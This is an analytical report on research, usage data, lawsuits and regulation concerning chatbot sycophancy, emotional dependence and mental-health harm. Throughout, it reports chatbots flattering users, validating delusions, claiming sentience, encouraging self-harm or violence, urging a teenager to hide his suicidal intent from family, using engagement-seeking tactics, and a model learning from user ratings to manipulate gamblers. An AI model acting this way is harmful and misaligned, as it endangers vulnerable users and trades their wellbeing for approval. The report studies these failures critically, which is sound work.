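A month of relationship-seeking chat brought no measurable benefit or harm to wellbeing. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05, based on combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. People who discussed personal matters ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics. Compared with people who had chatted only once, the personal group was no worse off, while the politics group had improved. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a missed benefit more than a direct harm, though they had not randomly assigned people between the month-long and single-chat studies.

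These results are the clearest experimental evidence against relying on short-term feedback. A developer who collected ratings after the first session would overestimate how engaging people find such a chatbot after a month. Return visits would not correct the mistake, because they reflect how much people want to use the chatbot as well as how much they like it.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran another four-week trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of three formats (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and one of three topic conditions (personal, non-personal or free choice), making nine groups. They measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence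 on the chatbot and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences).

The randomly assigned groups differed very little. With daily use held constant, people who used either voice scored 0.03–0.04 points lower than text users on a four-point loneliness scale, and 0.07–0.11 points lower on a five-point dependence scale. People assigned personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than those free to choose their topics, but slightly less dependent. These differences are not purely the result of random assignment, because the assignment also changed daily use. The engaging voice led people to use the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text.

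The more worrying result is that people who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose month went badly could have turned to the chatbot more as a result. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole sample, but the study had no group that went without a chatbot, so the season could explain either change.

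### When people like agreement and when they don't

Several experiments show that people do not always reward sycophancy. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) had participants answer factual questions with the help of either a chatbot designed to be sycophantic or standard ChatGPT. Those given the sycophantic chatbot reported trusting it less and were less likely to choose to keep using it. In an experiment with 224 people, *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) found that agreement raised trust when the chatbot kept a neutral tone. When the chatbot also paid compliments, agreement made it seem less authentic and lowered trust.

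| Experiment | Subject | The agreeable chatbot's rival | Verdict on the agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | One that disapproved of the user | Better and more trustworthy |
| Rathje and colleagues | Politics | One that challenged the user | Preferred, and seen as unbiased |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal advice | A neutral one and a challenging one | First choice of 54.6% |
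| Carro | Factual questions | Standard ChatGPT | Less trusted |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Economic and social decisions | An ordinary, already agreeable chatbot | Less useful and less enjoyable |

Differences in the comparison chatbot explain much of the disagreement between studies. People favoured the agreeable chatbot when the alternative opposed them, but disliked it when the alternative was an ordinary assistant, which already agreed a good deal. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral chatbot looks like an exception, but it was probably colder than anything people normally use, because a second model had stripped all validating language from its replies. People seem to like agreement up to a point. Kirk and colleagues found the same pattern for affection, with engagement and attachment both peaking at λ = 0.5 and falling at the highest λ.

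The subject of the conversation matters too. A chatbot that confirms a wrong answer is useless to someone who wants the right one. Carro's participants could check the answers to their factual questions, but someone told that his sister has treated him badly has no answer to check against. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment tended to pick the sycophantic chatbot because they felt it understood them best, and those who picked it were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

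The wording of the question also affects how people judge sycophantic chatbots. In tests of *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, people who were asked about sycophancy itself rated highly sycophantic chatbots more than two standard deviations above mildly sycophantic ones. Yet Rathje and colleagues' participants called such chatbots unbiased. People can apparently recognise uncritical agreement when a questionnaire draws their attention to it but overlook it when asked whether the chatbot is fair, and a thumbs-up button doesn't draw their attention to any particular quality.

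For training, a preference for flattery that peaks is less alarming than one that grows without limit, because ratings from typical users would stop rewarding further flattery once a model reached the peak. But those ratings can still push a model strongly towards the peak. If the two other chatbots in Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment had split the remaining votes equally, participants would have chosen the sycophantic one over each of them by about 2.4 to 1, and a reward model fitted to those choices would score it about 0.9 points higher. By comparison, the crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' audit gave agreement a lead of at most 0.24 points.

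Average ratings peaked at a λ of about 0.5, where attachment was also greatest, so the most popular dose was not the safest. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 had a λ of about 0.28, so a developer who followed average ratings would have increased it. The preferred dose also differs between users. A model with access to users' histories could learn to agree more with those who reward agreement, as Williams and colleagues' models did with gameable users.

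### From volunteers to people in crisis

Most of these participants were ordinary adults from survey panels. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to spare people distress, and excluded anyone who couldn't recall a suitable one. Fang and colleagues' sample reported moderate loneliness and very little dependence at the start. Such precautions are right, but they exclude the conversations most likely to end badly, such as those with people who are suicidal or losing touch with reality. Trials of purpose-built therapy chatbots recruit people with symptoms, but they test a different kind of product.

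Cheng and colleagues found that the effects held across age, personality and experience with AI, and concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise found no stronger effects in people with weaker social ties. These results count somewhat against the view that only fragile people respond to sycophancy. But the changes in judgment and satisfaction were modest, and the traits studied did not include mania or psychosis.

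Averages can hide serious harm to a few users in these experiments too. In the earlier example of a chatbot that harmed 1% of its users, average wellbeing fell by only 0.005 standard deviations, a tenth of the margin of error in Kirk and colleagues' study. Four weeks of short daily chats may also be too little to reveal such harm. The heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged under 28 minutes a day.

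None of the experiments tested where sycophancy comes from. The researchers produced sycophancy with written instructions and relationship-seeking with a steering vector, so the results would be the same whether real chatbots had learned such behaviour from thumbs ratings, paid raters or pre-training text. Han and colleagues' trial at Meta did compare a chatbot trained on users' heart reactions with one that was not, but it did not measure those users' wellbeing.

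## Usage data, chat logs and clinician surveys: how common the harm is

Companies hold records of hundreds of millions of users, so they can look directly for rare harms that small experiments miss. But they have mostly counted users in distress or cases of chatbots flattering users, and neither count measures how many people chatbots have harmed.

### Distress among hundreds of millions of users

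The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, asked outside experts to review its definitions, and used a detection system to flag conversations with those signs. It published only percentages, so the totals below assume 800 million weekly users, the same figure that the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* used to calculate the first two.

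| Sign | Share of weekly users | Implied number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the totals can't be added together. The figures describe October 2025, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate. They also cover a single week. If the same people show these signs every week, the yearly total is about the same as the weekly one, but if different people do, it is many times larger.

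Because these signs are so rare, small detection errors can greatly change the estimate. If 500 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, a system that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else will flag 400 people correctly and about 300 by mistake, which gives OpenAI's figure of 0.07%. If it wrongly flags 0.06% instead, the estimate rises to 0.10%, even though the number of real cases is the same. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases.

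Even a perfect count would not measure harm, because the first row includes both people whose mania ChatGPT made worse and people who were manic before opening it and called a doctor on its advice. Emotional attachment is closer to an effect of the product, since nobody becomes attached to ChatGPT without using it. OpenAI's guide is meant to distinguish healthy use from attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, obligations or wellbeing.

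OpenAI also estimated that its October update had reduced undesirable replies in these conversations by 65–80%. Clinicians who compared more than 1,800 replies found 39–52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. However, they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. This is good evidence that the replies improved, but none of these figures measures users' health.

Emotional use is also concentrated in a small group. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for cues such as pet names, loneliness and requests for support. They focused on about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken conversation feature. Each had ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of voice messages on a given day.

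Even in this group, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. This pattern is probably far rarer among ChatGPT users as a whole, because the researchers started with the heaviest voice users, and most cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text.

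Phang and colleagues followed the group for three months. Most people's use of emotional language stayed level or declined, while a small number used more of it over time. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in those people's lives had caused the increase.

### Sycophancy in ordinary advice and in delusional conversations

Researchers can also look for harm by counting the behaviour that might cause it. Anthropic's own report, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), describes the sample of a million Claude conversations mentioned earlier. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000 conversations, and in 37,657 of those the user wanted guidance on what to do in their own life. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of these guidance conversations.

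The sycophancy rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships, but people asked about relationships far more often. Based on the published percentages, relationships account for roughly 1,100 of the 3,400 sycophantic conversations. Those 3,400 are about half a percent of the 639,000 conversations, though the researchers graded only conversations about personal guidance.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they didn't. Users pushed back most often about relationships. For example, the man with the silent sister might respond to a cautious reply by listing everything she has done wrong.

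The widely reported halving of sycophancy between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 was measured in a stress test. Researchers took real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, gave the new model part of each conversation as if the earlier replies were its own, and graded how it continued. The test measures how well a model recovers from a bad start, so the rate in ordinary use may have changed by a different amount. Anthropic also can't say how much of the improvement came from its new training data, because much else changed between the models.

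The study does not follow users after the conversation, so it can't show how many of the sycophantic replies caused harm. Some people told Claude that they could not get or afford professional help, so their only realistic alternative to imperfect advice may have been no advice.

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected chat logs, from users or their families, for 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some volunteered through a survey advertised online and by word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people emotionally harmed by AI, and journalists referred a few. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions.

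The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to read closely. After studying samples, the researchers defined 28 codes, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient" or "the user expresses suicidal thoughts". Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted each relevant code, using the three preceding messages as context. A score of at least 7 counted as a match for most codes, but codes about self-harm or violence required at least 9.

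Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters on 77.9% of 560 test messages. The researchers also read every message it had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent, even with the stricter threshold.

The paper gives the share of the chatbots' messages that were sycophantic as over 70% in one place and over 80% in another. These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 9%, because the two studies counted different things. Anthropic's grader looked for excessive agreement or praise in whole conversations. Moore and colleagues counted single messages, and their category includes plain summaries of what the user has said, which good therapists also give. Such summaries appeared in 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. More worryingly, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance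 in 37.5% of messages, and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%.

The chatbots also handled crises inconsistently. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in 17% of cases. The paper gives the rate of encouraging violence as a third of cases in one passage and 17% in another. These failures are serious whichever figure is correct and however common such conversations are.

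A sample chosen for harm can't show how common the harm is, because nobody knows how many users the 19 came from. It also can't show that sycophancy caused the harm without similar logs from people who were fine. Suppose that one user in 10,000 develops a delusion, and that 90% of those users had a heavily sycophantic chatbot. The study supplies only the 90% figure, but comparing the risks also requires knowing what share of all users had such a chatbot. If 60% did, the risk was 1.5 in 10,000 with heavy sycophancy and 0.25 in 10,000 without it, a sixfold difference. If 90% did, the risk was the same either way.

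Because of the same gap, the finding that 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o doesn't show that the model was especially harmful. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model until August 2025, so many unharmed people were using it too.

Even with a comparison group, the order of events would be unclear. Conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message in which the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to turn romantic. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations and call for longitudinal studies.

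### What psychologists notice in their patients

Clinicians can see something of how people are doing outside the chat. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports an April 2026 survey of 1,242 licensed American psychologists. Those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots described what they had noticed. The table also draws on two fuller accounts of the survey, epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026) for the result on positive communication and Dolan's *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap as patients increasingly turn to AI* (2026) for the result on unhealthy communication.

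| What psychologists noticed in patients | Share of these psychologists |
|---|---|
| Feeling supported or validated by a chatbot | 68% |
| Positive communication with a chatbot | 49% |
| Using a chatbot to reinforce healthy coping skills | 41% |
| Developing some dependency on a chatbot | 36% |
| Unhealthy communication with a chatbot | 25% |
| Developing distorted thinking or delusions | 15% |

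The percentages in the last row are shares of psychologists, not patients, and a psychologist could answer yes after seeing one affected patient. If each psychologist had 20 patients who used chatbots, and each patient independently had a 0.8% chance of developing distorted thinking, about 15% of psychologists would see at least one case, which matches the survey. On the same assumptions, a 5.5% chance of feeling validated would produce the survey's 68%. The survey therefore shows that many psychologists have come across both the benefits and the problems, but not how many patients experience either.

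Feeling validated could also count as either a benefit or a harm. It may be a relief for an isolated patient, but it is part of the harm if the chatbot is validating a distorted belief.

The psychologists' opinions were mixed as well. Just over half (54%) were comfortable with some patients using chatbots, and 40% were optimistic that chatbots could help when no professional was available. But 93% had concerns about certain patients, and 97% agreed that chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviour or delusional beliefs. The 97% figure is weak evidence of how often this happens, because the question was only about whether it may happen.

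Only 6.3% of the eligible psychologists completed the survey. Those who had seen a striking case, good or bad, may have been more willing to respond. The survey also leaves out people without a therapist, who may be in more danger because nobody is watching for warning signs.

### Why distress and heavy use go together

In a survey published in *JMIR Mental Health*, Ueda and co-authors (2026) found that the odds of using AI for mental health support were 1.71 times as high among people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety as among others. People with suicidal thoughts had 2.42 times the odds of being heavy users.

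A correlation like this can arise even if chatbots harm nobody. Suppose that 20% of a population is distressed, and that 30% of distressed people use a chatbot for support, compared with 20% of everyone else, which is close to the difference in the survey. About 27% of chatbot users will then be distressed, against 18% of non-users, purely because of who chose to use one. Even if chatbots relieved the distress of a quarter of the distressed users, about 20% of users would still be distressed, more than the 18% of non-users.

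A company might also make the mistake of dismissing the correlation because selection alone can produce it. A chatbot could still be making some of those distressed people worse.

Following the same users before and after a model change would remove the stable differences between people who use chatbots and people who don't. It would not be enough alone, because people often seek help when they feel worst and then improve anyway. The researchers would also need similar users who stayed on the old model. The effect of the change is then

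(after − before, for users who switched) − (after − before, for users who stayed).

If distress scores fell from 12 to 10 among those who switched and from 12 to 11 among those who stayed, the new model would account for one point of the improvement. Letting people choose when to switch would bring the selection problem back, so the company should set each person's switching date at random.

When a company removes a model from everyone at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in ChatGPT in February 2026, no group stays on the old version for comparison. It is also hard to separate the effect of the new model from the effect of losing the old one. Someone who felt worse that month may have been grieving for a companion, and might have felt better by the summer.

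Phang and colleagues believe that users should know about experiments on their emotional wellbeing and agree to take part. Volunteers would be less representative, but randomly assigning them after they agreed would still make the two groups comparable. Dropout could make the groups less comparable. Of the 2,539 people recruited for the four-week ChatGPT trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, only 981 finished. If the people who fared worst were more likely to drop out, the trial would underestimate harm.

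None of these company studies makes the comparison. Phang and colleagues followed the same people for three months but did not compare them before and after a model change. OpenAI's October figures and Anthropic's stress test compare models, but only by their replies. Anthropic has proposed interviewing people after they receive guidance from Claude, which would at least show what they did with it.

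## Lawsuits, press investigations and clinical cases, and the rules that followed

Lawsuits and clinical reports record what happened to people after their conversations ended, which company data rarely do. Many include long transcripts, but these don't show why a model replied as it did. Lawyers, reporters and doctors also choose cases because they ended badly. Even clear evidence that a chatbot contributed to someone's harm doesn't show that ratings or engagement shaped the chatbot.

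### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. In October their lawyers, Edelson PC, filed an expanded *First Amended Complaint*, which quotes months of his chats with GPT-4o. He began by asking for help with homework in September 2024, and by late autumn he was telling the chatbot about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". It later gave him information about suicide methods and treated his wish to die as reasonable.

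In one exchange, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign for his family to find so that someone would stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to. The reply fits a chatbot that acts as a person's only confidant. Ordinary sycophancy doesn't explain it, because ChatGPT opposed what Adam had just said he wanted. Training on engagement could lead a chatbot to act as an only confidant, but so could the many stories about secret friendships in pre-training text.

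The family alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to create dependence, and relies partly on the company's published rules. Guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, which included instructions to let distressed users feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section on taking care in risky situations. According to TIME (2025), the family's amended complaint alleges intentional misconduct, where the earlier version alleged reckless indifference. The change could increase the damages, but the lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them.

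These documents show that OpenAI wanted the model to stay in the conversation, but not why. In the same passage, OpenAI told the model to provide crisis resources and encourage people to seek support, and a company might reasonably worry that a flat refusal would feel like rejection to someone in despair. The Model Spec is also a set of written rules, not a record of what users rewarded, and a model could learn to follow it without user ratings.

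The complaint also links the changed rules to Adam's use of ChatGPT, which rose from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March 2025. But a teenager whose depression is getting worse may use it more under any rules.

The complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", and PPC Land reports that Florida's later suit cites the same statement. OpenAI was describing the update it began releasing on 24 April 2025, thirteen days after Adam died, so the thumbs reward added in that update played no part in his death. OpenAI was already using thumbs ratings in training before then, and these may have had some influence, but the statement is not evidence of it.

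The complaint itself supplies several rival explanations:

- **Long conversations.** On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. The complaint notes that GPT-4o scored 100% on single-prompt tests about self-harm instructions but 73.5% on tests with several turns. The two tests are different, so the gap may not be due to length alone.
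- **Memory.** ChatGPT stored personal details by default and could use them to shape its replies.
- **Weak crisis handling.** According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems recognised injuries in Adam's photographs but never ended a conversation, although ChatGPT would refuse a request for copyrighted song lyrics.

Any of these could have contributed to the same replies from a model that had never been trained on user ratings.

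OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility. In its court answer, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it blamed Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT. The company said the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times, and that he got around its warnings by claiming to be building a character. It also said he had been having suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. Much of this is compatible with the family's account, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still talk someone out of alerting his family.

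In February 2026, the California Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated the case with at least eight others. The cases raise common questions of law and fact and will proceed together in San Francisco, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents several of the plaintiffs. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Tech Justice Law expected four newly filed suits to join the proceeding.

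### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in early 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where people create and talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, according to the suit, he felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot named after a *Game of Thrones* character. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) adds that, according to the suit, he withdrew from his family and the app did not respond adequately when he mentioned self-harm. According to court documents, the bot encouraged him to "come home" to it moments before his death.

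The chatbot's persona is a strong alternative explanation. A fictional lover who asks someone to come home is acting in character, and a model can learn that from novels. The model may also have failed to recognise what "come home" meant to a boy who had talked about dying, which would be a failure of crisis handling. Sewell died more than a year before the GPT-4o update and used another company's product, so his case provides no evidence about OpenAI's use of thumbs ratings as a reward. Character.AI might have trained its models on engagement, as Chai did, but showing that would require Character.AI's training records.

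Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025, the judge allowed most claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech. Google said it had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model. In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the design had caused the death.

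Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in autumn 2025. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and began looking for a buyer.

### Torres, Irwin and Brooks

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in New York, had been using ChatGPT for spreadsheets. In May 2025 he asked it about the idea that reality is a simulation. Kashmir Hill reported his case in the *New York Times* that June, based partly on a transcript he had given her. The chatbot told him that he was one of a few people meant to wake others from a false world. It also advised him to stop taking prescribed medication and to see less of other people. He had no known history of psychosis but was recovering from a painful break-up.

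When Torres became suspicious and challenged ChatGPT, it replied that it had lied to and manipulated him and had done the same to others. This reply is poor evidence, because a chatbot has no general access to other people's conversations and cannot reliably report why its training made it reply in a certain way. Torres already suspected manipulation, so the model may have been agreeing with him again.

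Torres's transcript shows a clearer pattern of agreement than Adam Raine's, but here too the reward added in April cannot be the whole cause. Torres's conversations about the simulation took place after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update. The version that replaced it may also have been sycophantic, so ratings could still have contributed. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might unintentionally reinforce existing negative behaviour. Torres's case is still known only through the press, without the sworn testimony or internal records that a trial could provide.

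Two men with similar experiences have sued. According to Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025), Jacob Irwin came to believe he had found a theory that would allow faster-than-light travel, and spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities. The complaint alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" while knowing this would cause some users to suffer psychosis. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025) for Allan Brooks makes the same allegation in the same words. The repetition suggests a general theory about the product, which the lawyers would still have to connect to what happened to each man. Both suits are part of the coordinated proceeding.

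Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in August 2025 that Brooks had spent three weeks convinced he had made a mathematical breakthrough. He began to doubt it after consulting Google's Gemini, which told him that the discovery was very unlikely to be real. Chandra and colleagues' simulation leaves out this kind of independent source, which can break the loop. The case suggests that the long conversation mattered as well as the model, because Gemini had not helped to develop the idea in the earlier exchanges.

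### A patient who became ill twice

Joseph Pierre and colleagues published a fuller medical account, *"You're Not Crazy"*, in *Innovations in Clinical Neuroscience* in 2025. Their patient was a 26-year-old woman with no previous psychosis or mania who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The doctors read her chat logs and found that the chatbot had validated and encouraged the belief, including by telling her that she wasn't crazy.

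She had also been taking prescribed stimulants for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder and had recently gone without sleep, and both can contribute to psychosis. Her delusions disappeared after she was admitted to hospital and given antipsychotic medication. They returned three months later, after she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulants and resumed spending long periods with chatbots.

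Several possible causes returned together, so the relapse cannot show how much the chatbot contributed, although a symptom that returns with a suspected cause is often useful evidence in medicine. The logs show that the chatbot reinforced the belief while she was ill. They contain nothing about the model's training, and a doctor cannot find out whether thumbs ratings had made that reassurance more likely. The report is a clinical paper, not a legal claim, so there is also no company response to compare it with.

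### What psychiatrists disagree about

"AI psychosis" is a popular label, not a recognised diagnosis. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can involve delusions (firmly held false beliefs), hallucinations and disordered thinking. James MacCabe, a psychiatrist at King's College London, told *Wired* in 2025 that the reported cases mainly involve delusions and "AI delusional disorder" would be a more accurate name.

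The deeper disagreement is about what the chatbot contributes, and each view predicts something different:

- **A new illness.** Some patients have no history of psychosis, and their delusions develop within conversations with a chatbot. If this is a distinct condition, doctors should find cases without the usual risk factors, and with a course unlike that of known disorders.
- **A trigger.** Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, suggested in 2023 that chatbots might bring on delusions in people already prone to psychosis. If so, heavy use should lead to more first episodes and relapses, or to earlier ones, much as sleep loss can.
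- **New content for an existing illness.** Delusions have long incorporated the technology of their time. In 1919, the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that a machine was controlling their thoughts. On this view, the number of people who become psychotic stays the same, and chatbots only change what they believe.

Pierre's patient had no earlier psychosis, which seems to favour a new illness, but stimulants and lack of sleep make a trigger more plausible. The argument about changing content has good historical support, but it underestimates one difference. A radio cannot answer a listener who thinks it is sending him secret messages, whereas a chatbot can confirm the suspicion and add details. Hamilton Morrin and colleagues made a similar point about interaction in their 2025 preprint *Delusions by Design?*

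If doctors routinely asked about chatbot use, hospitals could compare how often first episodes occur among similar people with and without heavy use. A collection of striking cases cannot supply that comparison, which would help estimate how many people chatbots make ill. The comparison matters less for deciding whether a chatbot should endorse a delusion, because endorsing one could prolong an episode or delay treatment even if the illness would have begun anyway.

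### What the filings reveal about engagement

The lawsuits could reveal details that OpenAI has not disclosed, such as how much weight it gave to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. So far, the filings contain many more claims about motive than records of training.

Florida's attorney general filed a *Complaint* (2026) in June, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix explain that these eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without basis that its products were safe. The states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and dependence. Private plaintiffs make similar claims. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes a suit over the death of a 15-year-old, in which the plaintiffs call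 ChatGPT a platform designed to maximise engagement, and two others in which adults allege "AI-induced psychosis".

The state suits may never establish where the sycophancy came from. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes the central allegation as marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed vulnerable users to serious risks. A state could conceivably prove that without showing whether a harmful reply came from user ratings, paid raters or pre-training text. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* predicts that other states will adapt Kentucky's earlier complaint to their own consumer and privacy laws.

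Some of the evidence in the complaints is also weaker than it sounds. PPC Land reports that Florida's complaint draws on a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, which found that ChatGPT says "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio alone doesn't show sycophancy, because "yes" would usually be the correct answer if most of those users were right or were asking for help that ChatGPT could properly give.

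Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported the best-known internal document about engagement, a memo with a target for daily users. But the memo dates from six months after Adam Raine's death, and it does not show whether the company turned that target into a reward signal.

A state investigation may produce better evidence. In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on many subjects, including its models' sycophancy and how it maintains user engagement, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. OpenAI confirmed that it was working with state attorneys general (Miller, 2026, *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure*).

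The most useful records would be the reward weights and saved versions of the model from before and after training on user feedback. An expert could give each version the same transcript up to a critical message and compare the replies. This comparison would not show whether a reply had changed what the person did.

### Rules on disclosure, dependence and training

Lawmakers and regulators have acted before the courts have settled these questions. The table shows which measures apply to the signals that companies train on. The entry for China describes the draft its internet regulator published in December 2025; the measures took effect on 15 July 2026.

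| Measure | Disclosure and crisis response | Engagement or dependence | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Notice that the chatbot is artificial if users could be misled, and a protocol for suicidal users | Reminders to known minors every three hours to take a break | No limit |
| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | Regular notices that the companion is not human, and referral of suicidal users to crisis services | No separate limit | No limit |
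| China's draft measures | Reminders after two hours of use, and a human to take over in a suicide crisis | No designing for addiction or to replace social contact | Separate consent needed to train on users' conversations |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry, opened in September 2025 | Questions about warnings and safety monitoring | Questions about how companies make money from engagement | Can bring practices to light, but sets no limit |
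| State attorneys general's letter, December 2025 | Requests to report incidents and notify affected users | Request to keep revenue goals separate from safety decisions | Request for sycophancy tests, but no limit on rewards |

Earlier drafts of California's SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging users to use the product more or rewarding them at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do to keep people playing. The legislature removed that provision, along with a requirement to report how often chatbots brought up suicide themselves.

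The deleted provision regulated how a chatbot behaves, so it would not have banned training on message counts outright. But it could have made such training legally risky, because a company that rewarded its model for every extra message would have struggled to argue that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent its chatbot from encouraging use. The provision might also have covered a tactic tested in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, where a companion chatbot answered a goodbye by hinting that it had one more thing to say. The final law does not prohibit that tactic unless it breaks some other rule.

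A second California bill, AB 1064, dealt with sycophancy more directly. It would have restricted children's access to companion chatbots that could foreseeably put validating a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or the child's safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying it was so broad that it might keep minors from using such tools at all. His objection is partly reasonable, since nearly any chatbot can foreseeably validate a false belief at some point. A limit on how often a model does so in a standard test would be easier to comply with, although companies could then train for the test.

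New York's law requires a notice at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that. Such notices help people who have mistaken a chatbot for a person. They would probably have done little for Torres, who knew he was talking to ChatGPT and trusted it anyway. Crisis protocols address a more serious danger, but they depend on recognising the crisis, and a user who is happily convinced he has discovered new physics may never mention self-harm.

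China's draft goes furthest because it covers both design goals and training data. But a rule against designing for dependence could miss dependence that nobody intended. Williams and colleagues' model learned from ratings to encourage gamblers, though they had not told it to. A regulator who looked only at the company's stated goals would find nothing wrong. The consent rule would reduce the number of conversations available for training but would not change which behaviour training rewards. If the people who consent are also those most attached to the chatbot, their approval could even have more influence on training.

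The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to answer questions. The inquiry focuses on children and teenagers. The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the inquiry's immediate value is the information it can obtain.

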